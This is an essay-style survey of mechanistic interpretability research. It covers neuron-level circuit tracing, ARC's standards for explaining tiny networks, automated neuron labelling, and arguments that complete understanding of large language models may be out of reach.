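In 2026, Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas trace using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of learned features. They point out that Anthropic never reported how well its tracing method works with neurons in place of the transcoder's features, so nobody knows how much the transcoder adds. Using the model's own neurons removes the need for error terms. But Arora and colleagues still fix attention and normalisation when they calculate contributions, so their circuits also don't explain why heads attend where they do.

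The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and kept those that contributed at least 0.5%. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand. The contributions of the 257 neurons add up to at least 128%, because an early neuron often acts through later ones and the method counts the same effect several times. The sum of the contributions in such a circuit therefore doesn't show what share of the answer the circuit explains.

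The labels in the circuit are also less precise than they look in a diagram. The automatic description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston, and that of one neuron in the "say Austin" group is about words that end in "un". The group names describe what the neurons seem to do for this question, and the neurons may also do other things elsewhere. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

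They think a reasonably comprehensive circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), is a pipeline that traces and describes circuits from start to finish, and they say it largely addresses these problems.

AI agents now do other parts of the work. For example, they described neurons for Tigges and colleagues and chose neurons for some of Shone and Dunlap's safety tests. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the explanation of polysemantic neurons among several agents, because methods that allow only one description per neuron tend to produce vague generalisations. Cammarata wants agents to test explanations of circuits as well.

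### What Hilton's estimate counts

Jacob Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. This is a judgement, since there is no agreed unit to measure. It is very unlikely to be the share of neurons with a useful label. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, has 442,368 MLP neurons, so 0.01% would be about 44 neurons, and researchers have labelled many more than 44 in models of similar size.

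A better guide is the standard of understanding at his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers do not fully understand the next largest they have seriously worked on, which has 432.

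ARC requires an explanation of a network to give an estimate of how well the network performs, based on its structure and not on running it on examples. The simplest test of such an estimate is to compare it with random sampling. One 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. Testing it on 1,000 random lists would measure that accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, so an explanation should give an estimate at least that precise with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider an explanation that met this standard a major breakthrough.

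A stricter test, which ARC calls surprise accounting, measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. ARC's smallest worked example is a network with 10 parameters that picks the second-largest of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. To explain its accuracy, the researchers checked the signs of all 10 parameters and whether four of them were larger than 1. Each of these 14 checks could have gone either way, so each counts as one bit. Four comparisons between other quantities add 4 bits. Two pairs of quantities also had to be equal to within one part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits per pair and brings the total to 40. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, and ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that condition.

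This explanation checks each region of possible inputs separately. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for deeper networks it would soon need more bits than the weights contain.

ARC found approximate formulas for 5 of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network. After the inputs 3, 7 and 5, one neuron holds about 7, the largest number before the latest one, and another holds about 2, the gap between the largest number so far and the latest. The researchers also built a similar network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the remaining neurons have denser connections, and the small errors in the formulas matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore still can't explain from the weights why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

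Counting the neurons with a recognisable job would give this network a score of 31%, but nobody has yet explained it by ARC's standard, which measures how much of the whole network's performance follows from what people know about its parts. The same difference in standards could explain why Hilton's estimate differs from Cammarata's claim that most neurons in large models are legible.

By ARC's standard, 0.01% might be too high. A network of 32 parameters is about 0.0000004% the size of Qwen3-8B, and nobody has explained even that much of a large model to the same standard. Most researchers would find the standard too strict, since an explanation can correctly identify the "Texas" step without predicting the model's accuracy to several decimal places. But it is the right kind of standard for estimating how often a model will fail on untested inputs.

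### From a list of neurons to an account of a model

Automated systems can already run experiments on every neuron of a model the size of Qwen3-8B. The website *Neuron Persona Library* shows the results of pushing each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled the replies. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, or about 4%, Qwen3-8B said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7 made it say that it was a smallpox virus.

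The results do not come close to describing what each neuron does. The pushes could be larger than the model's whole residual vector, and a neuron might act differently with another question. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the researchers changed only the batching, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in every batch layout they tried. No person has checked the labels. But the project shows that the number of neurons is no longer an obstacle, since the researchers covered all of them with 1.9 million replies, including retries.

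Interactions between neurons are much harder to test exhaustively, because the 442,368 neurons form about 98 billion pairs. Pushing both neurons in every pair, in all four combinations of up and down, would take about 442,000 times as many trials as pushing each neuron separately. If the single-neuron trials took one day, the pair trials would take about 1,200 years at the same speed. Testing interactions among three neurons would involve about 14 quadrillion groups.

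Researchers would not need to test every pair. About 2.7 billion pairs are in the same layer, where neurons cannot affect each other directly while processing the same token. For the rest, a computer can calculate the direct connection between two neurons from their weights, and a modern chip could do this for the whole model in seconds. It is harder to distinguish the connections that matter from the interference that Turner and colleagues described. Neurons also influence each other through attention, which depends on the prompt.

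Restricting the search to neurons that are active together would still leave about 5 billion pairs for a single token, roughly a twentieth of the number in the whole model. This assumes 100,000 active neurons, which is plausible for Qwen3-8B given inneratom-ai's counts. Tracing one answer narrows the search much further, since the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit form fewer than 33,000 pairs. Automation is therefore most promising for explaining a particular behaviour.

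Amodei wrote in 2025 that he expected a model to contain millions of circuits that interact in complex ways, and that people had found only a small number by hand. If there were a million and each took a person three hours, the work would take about 1,500 working years. AI agents could plausibly do that much work by running in parallel. But a list of a million separate circuits would not explain how they interact, and nobody would know whether it was complete.

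Checking the agents' work is another problem. If each label in a circuit independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that every label was right would be about 31% for the 23 labels in the hand-picked Dallas circuit and about 2 in a million for all 257 neurons. A few wrong labels need not ruin an explanation, but a reader who can't tell which ones are wrong has to rely on further experiments, which agents would probably also run. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as its own research programme and propose guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis.

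One way to reduce the work is to explain only what further training changed in a model. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models that had received further training with the same neurons in the original models. They found that the extra training reused functions the neurons already had, and built auditing methods that find a hidden behaviour from the changes in the weights. For a model like Qwen3-8B, this requires one comparison per neuron instead of one per pair of neurons. It can reveal what the extra training added, but not anything harmful that was already in the original model.

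ARC wants to automate explanation. Its researchers regard the analysis of individual neurons as preparation for finding an algorithm that takes a network's weights and estimates any quantity of interest, such as the probability of a rare failure. The algorithm would not have to list pairs of neurons or describe anything in words. It might reach a correct answer in a way that no person could follow, and ARC accepts that "interpretability" may not be the right name for this approach.

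## Arguments that complete understanding is out of reach

ARC would accept an explanation that no person could follow. Most people who hope to reverse-engineer a model want one they can read and use, and there are several arguments that they will never get one.

### Explanations that are too long

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that an advanced model probably can't be explained in a text short enough for a person to hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while the explanation should ideally be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If so short a text captured what the model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that works as well, and nobody has managed this.

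A paragraph of 1,000 bytes contains 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such paragraphs. A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so there are far more possible files of that size than paragraphs, and almost none of the files can have an exact description that short. But training doesn't pick a file at random. One network trained to add mod 113 has well over 100,000 weights, yet a few lines of trigonometry account for most of what it does.

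A short description of a network can also fail to explain how it works. Lillicrap and Kording pointed out in 2019 that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code, the training data and the random starting weights together determine the trained network almost exactly. Someone who reads the code learns how the network was produced, but very little about how it recognises a dog.

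Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that a short explanation keeps a model's main patterns but loses the edge cases, which is often where the risks are. They think much of a model's complexity deals with these cases, in which no simple rule gives the right answer. The athletes in Google DeepMind's study are a mild example, since any full account has to list each athlete's sport.

The best reply is that no one person has to understand the whole explanation at once. Nobody holds all the source code of an operating system in mind, but programmers can find and understand the part they need because the code is organised in layers. Someone could likewise consult the list of athletes' sports only when a question depends on it, and different people could know different parts. The explanation might be as long as the model. This approach would work only if people could understand each part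 without constantly referring to the others, and nobody has shown this for a large model.

Computers can also check proofs that nobody has read in full. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The web page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) lists human understanding of the text as "some parts", yet the result is secure. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they intend, as Stefan Szeider did for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). That step is the difficulty with language models, because nobody knows how to write "never deceives its users" as a formal statement about weights.

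Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying models from the top down, by looking at patterns of activity across many neurons. They note that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. This may well be more productive, but their objection that explanations lose edge cases applies here too. A summary of broad patterns probably loses more of them than an account of neurons and circuits would.

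### Circuits that are too hard to find

A usable explanation might exist but take too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed how hard it is to find circuits, which they define as sets of neurons, in networks that consist only of MLP layers. One of their problems is to take a network, a single input and a number u, and either find at most u neurons that on their own produce the same output as the whole network for that input, or report that no such set exists.

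Researchers can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but there are far too many possible circuits to try them all. Even in GPT-2 small, the 144 attention heads can form about 3 × 10²⁸ different sets of 26.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check that quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for them all. Nearly everyone in the field believes that P and NP differ, in which case no such algorithm exists.

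| Problem | Result | No fast general algorithm if |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that reproduce the output on one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Find at most u neurons that reproduce the output on every input | Complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP | P ≠ NP |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Count the circuits of at most u neurons that reproduce the output on one input | #P-complete | P ≠ NP |
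| Find a small circuit, or a circuit in a network with few layers | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Find neurons that are active on every example of a concept and on none of a second set of inputs | In P | A fast algorithm exists |

The row on W[1] concerns whether a hard problem becomes manageable when some quantity k is small. In a network of n neurons, k might be the number of layers or the size of the circuit. FPT is the class of problems for which a small k does help, because k can make the calculation longer but doesn't raise the power of n. If n is 1,000 and k is 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏn² steps needs about a billion, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. A W[1]-hard problem has no algorithm of the first kind unless FPT and W[1] are the same class. Keeping networks shallow therefore doesn't make the search easy in general. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that several kinds of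 approximate answer are just as hard to get. Ruling out fast randomised methods requires an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

The last row of the table may help explain why researchers have surveyed every neuron in some models but traced few circuits. A computer can find neurons that respond to a concept by checking them one at a time, but a circuit depends on which neurons are combined.

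None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The hypothesis implies both P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], but both could be true even if it is false.

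The refutation does remove one argument for FPT ≠ W[1]. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the hypothesis had implied that the obvious method of finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points is close to the best possible. Finding such points is the standard example of a W[1]-hard problem. Fortnow adds that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

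The new algorithm also doesn't make circuits easier to find in practice. It takes about 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n) steps, ignoring constants, and this exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes everything that fits in any computer's memory. Fortnow also notes that it gives nothing new for problems that need many more variables when rewritten as 3-SAT. Circuit finding could easily be one of these. Two layers of k neurons each have k² connections between them, and if each connection needs its own variable, even a method somewhat faster than 2 to the power k² is slower than trying every set of neurons.

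### Whether trained networks are worst cases

A worst-case result does not establish how hard the search is in the networks people train. Some of the proofs rely on networks designed to make the search hard, and gradient descent may never produce anything like them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often return circuits that are not faithful and the results vary with the task and the settings. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a method can also fail because it ablates parts badly or its data are noisy, however hard the search is.

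NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. Programs that solve logic problems like 3-SAT work reasonably well on many real cases, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that one could translate the search for a circuit that works on a single input into such a problem. The same translation almost certainly isn't available for circuits that must work on every input, which matter most to someone who wants to rule out rare failures.

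Researchers can also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be a breaking point, meaning that the circuit fails without it. Such a circuit is easy to find. If removing every neuron changes the output, researchers can remove half the neurons and check whether the output stays the same. If it does, they remove half of the rest, and if it doesn't, they put half of the removed neurons back. Repeating this finds a breaking point among the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B in about 19 steps, but the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

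Adolfi and colleagues think the best-known automatic method roughly achieves this. The method, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, goes through a network's parts and removes each one whose absence makes little difference. The circuit it finds can therefore be real without being the smallest or holding on other inputs.

### More than one explanation that fits

The usual way to test an explanation is to intervene on the network and see whether the output changes as predicted. But two different explanations can pass the same tests. Take a network with inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, that has to determine whether exactly one of them is 1. It has two neurons:

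h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

The network answers yes if h₁ − 2h₂ is above ½. One researcher concludes that h₁ counts the ones in the input, while another concludes that it only registers whether there are any, and that the network computes "at least one, but not both". Both interpretations correctly predict the answer for all four inputs, and also when someone copies either neuron's value from one input to another, in every possible combination.

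This disagreement is trivial, but larger ones occur. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), found that many different algorithms fit one small network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports a similar problem in language models, where different methods of finding circuits give different accounts of the same behaviour. It calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, and describes it as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

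Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about causal abstraction, a standard framework for such tests. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must output "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the results. To test whether the network does this, researchers choose an alignment map, which rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to the variable "first pair equal". They replace the values of those coordinates with values from another input, convert the vector back, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

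If the map can be as complicated as one likes, then any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions, which are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors.
- Every layer has, for each possible answer, some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

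If no two inputs share an activation vector, the vector identifies the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute any variable the algorithm uses and write it into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the map can convert the result into an activation vector that makes the later layers give the right answer. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, passing the test provides no information about the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

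On the matching task, flexible maps passed more than 80% of new tests in a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested a task in which a model has to supply the right one of two names in a sentence, as GPT-2 small does with Mary and John. With flexible maps, an algorithm for this task fitted Pythia models perfectly before any training. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. Because the algorithm can fit networks that can't do the task, such a fit doesn't show how a network does it.

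### Assumptions that give explanations content

The problem goes away if researchers limit the map to rotations. Suppose a layer holds two binary values, A and B, on separate axes, and researchers want to know whether the network has computed if exactly one of them is 1. Any rotated axis measures a weighted sum of A and B. No threshold on such a sum can separate (0, 1) and (1, 0), where exactly one value is 1, from (0, 0) and (1, 1), because both pairs average to (½, ½). So if a rotated axis does carry the answer, the network must have computed it by that layer. A more flexible map could compute the answer itself.

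Researchers who allow only rotations assume that the network represents its variables as directions. The experiments suggest that this restriction makes the test meaningful. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, rotations fit almost perfectly only after training, and the fit improved roughly as the model learned the task. The strictest option is to allow no rotation and look for each variable in its own set of neurons. This assumes that the neuron basis is privileged, and it generally gave the worst fit on the matching task. If neurons were the right units, though, a successful test on them would be stronger evidence than one that needed a rotation.

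Locatello and colleagues' theorem on disentangled representations also implies that data can't identify the right description without an added assumption. The circle of weekdays and Hewitt's steering vectors suggest that such an assumption may be wrong. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because strict maps may miss what the network does and flexible ones fit anything.

One could count the map's complexity against the explanation. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit, so measuring that complexity reveals something the score alone does not. Researchers who trained probes on activations spent years on the same trade-off without agreeing how much complexity a given accuracy should justify. ARC's method of counting bits is one possible answer, but ARC has so far managed it only for tiny networks.

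In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the search for the right explanation. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a model is well defined. If so, a better test can show which of two accounts is worse, as formal proofs did for the rival accounts of shuffle networks. If two accounts agree on every input and every intervention, no test can distinguish them, but then it hardly matters which one people use to predict or control the network.

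### Tools that mislead

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games, and could record every transistor at every moment. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some were essential for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games. Each transistor does one small step of a general operation, and *Donkey Kong* may depend on that operation more than the other games do. A similar result in a brain might therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that a region is specialised for the game. The activity of other transistors tracked the brightness of the screen, which also did not help explain how the processor works. The analyses found real patterns, but not the organisation that an engineer would describe.

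If the tools fail on a system that is already understood, their results on other systems are hard to trust. One reply is that the chip does have a complete explanation, which engineers give in layers, from transistors to logic gates to instructions. The experiment is therefore evidence against particular methods, not against the possibility of understanding.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that neural networks are unusually easy to study because researchers can observe everything, measure it precisely, run any counterfactual experiment and repeat it quickly. This is not very reassuring, since Jonas and Kording had nearly all of these advantages too. The paper also predicts that full reverse engineering will be possible with about as much effort as it would take to interpret a biological network, but no one has come close to a complete account of a human brain.

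Their failure suggests that researchers need good ideas about what to look for as well as access. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* reported in 2024 that, as far as its authors knew, researchers who found circuits in real language models had always started by writing down the whole algorithm they expected. Attribution graphs have since made this step unnecessary, but people still choose which prompts to trace and how to group the features.

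Analyses can also favour some features over others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to output two unrelated properties of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read them out in the same way. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the activations just before that layer, and the hard one only about 5%.

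The last layer can use both properties despite a tenfold difference in variance, because that is only about a threefold difference in the size of the signal, which larger weights can make up for. But a researcher looking for the directions with the most variance will find the easy property and probably miss the hard one. A dictionary could explain 95% of the variance and leave out half of what the network does. The easy property also skews comparisons between networks. The network trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

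The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and teaching them the hard feature first narrowed it. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads its signal over more dimensions.

Interventions only partly solve the problem. They can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually intervene on features that a biased method has already found. A strong intervention may also mask the effects of other mechanisms that normally contribute, so that the one under study looks like the only one.

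Homomorphic encryption is a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Lampinen and colleagues describe how a network that worked this way could compute anything while its activations looked meaningless to anyone without the key. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical limits like this may push networks towards simpler formats.

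The best remedy for the ordinary bias is to choose features by their effect on the output, as the J-lens and VPD do. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour. For their small network, such a description would immediately show that the easy feature can't account for all of the network's behaviour, but nobody has one for a large language model.

### Inputs that nobody tested

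Researchers test most explanations on samples of ordinary text, but the failures that worry people most may occur on text those samples rarely contain. Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado and also to a strange token that appears once in a billion tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens has a 99% chance of not including the strange token, in which case "responds to Colorado" would look like a perfect description.

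testingthewaters lists kinds of text on which it would be worth testing the neuron descriptions from Goodfire. They include patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself, nonsense, glitch tokens (rare tokens that make models behave oddly), system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later training, and attempts to trick the model into misbehaving. The post also suggests a simple standard. An explanation should help people predict what the model will do better than they could by just reading the prompt.

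Even small changes in the data can change the circuit that researchers find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which one search method found markedly different circuits after researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour. It also cites evidence that an explanation can look faithful on the data that produced it and fail elsewhere. The paper's method certifies that a circuit would stay the same if the examples changed by up to a fixed amount. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also seeks circuits with provable guarantees. These guarantees rule out some accidents of sampling, but a guarantee for bounded changes to a set of ordinary prompts doesn't cover a set of attacks or glitch tokens.

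The most promising reply is that people can reason from the weights, which determine what the model does on every input. Gao and colleagues' prediction about nested lists and Yip and colleagues' error bound both came from this kind of reasoning, but both concerned small models. In larger models, the build-up of small errors is still the main obstacle to useful bounds.

### What the arguments rule out

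A model's weights are technically a complete account of it. The question is whether people can have an account that they can use and have good reason to believe.

Only the non-uniqueness argument would rule out a complete explanation of a network, and only if researchers assumed nothing about how networks represent information. No amount of evidence would then let them choose between competing explanations. A network that computed on encrypted values would also have no readable explanation, but there is no evidence that ordinary training produces such a network.

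The argument from length rules out a short account, at least of the parts of a model that consist of arbitrary facts and exceptions. A long account that people consult in pieces could still be complete.

The complexity results, the microprocessor study and the bias towards simple features mainly show that complete understanding would take more work. Some searches may take too long and some popular tools give misleading answers, but other searches and tools are available.

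Rare inputs pose a different problem depending on how researchers check their explanations of a model. They only add to the work if researchers can derive what the model does from its weights. But researchers who can only test examples might have a complete explanation and never be able to know that it is complete.
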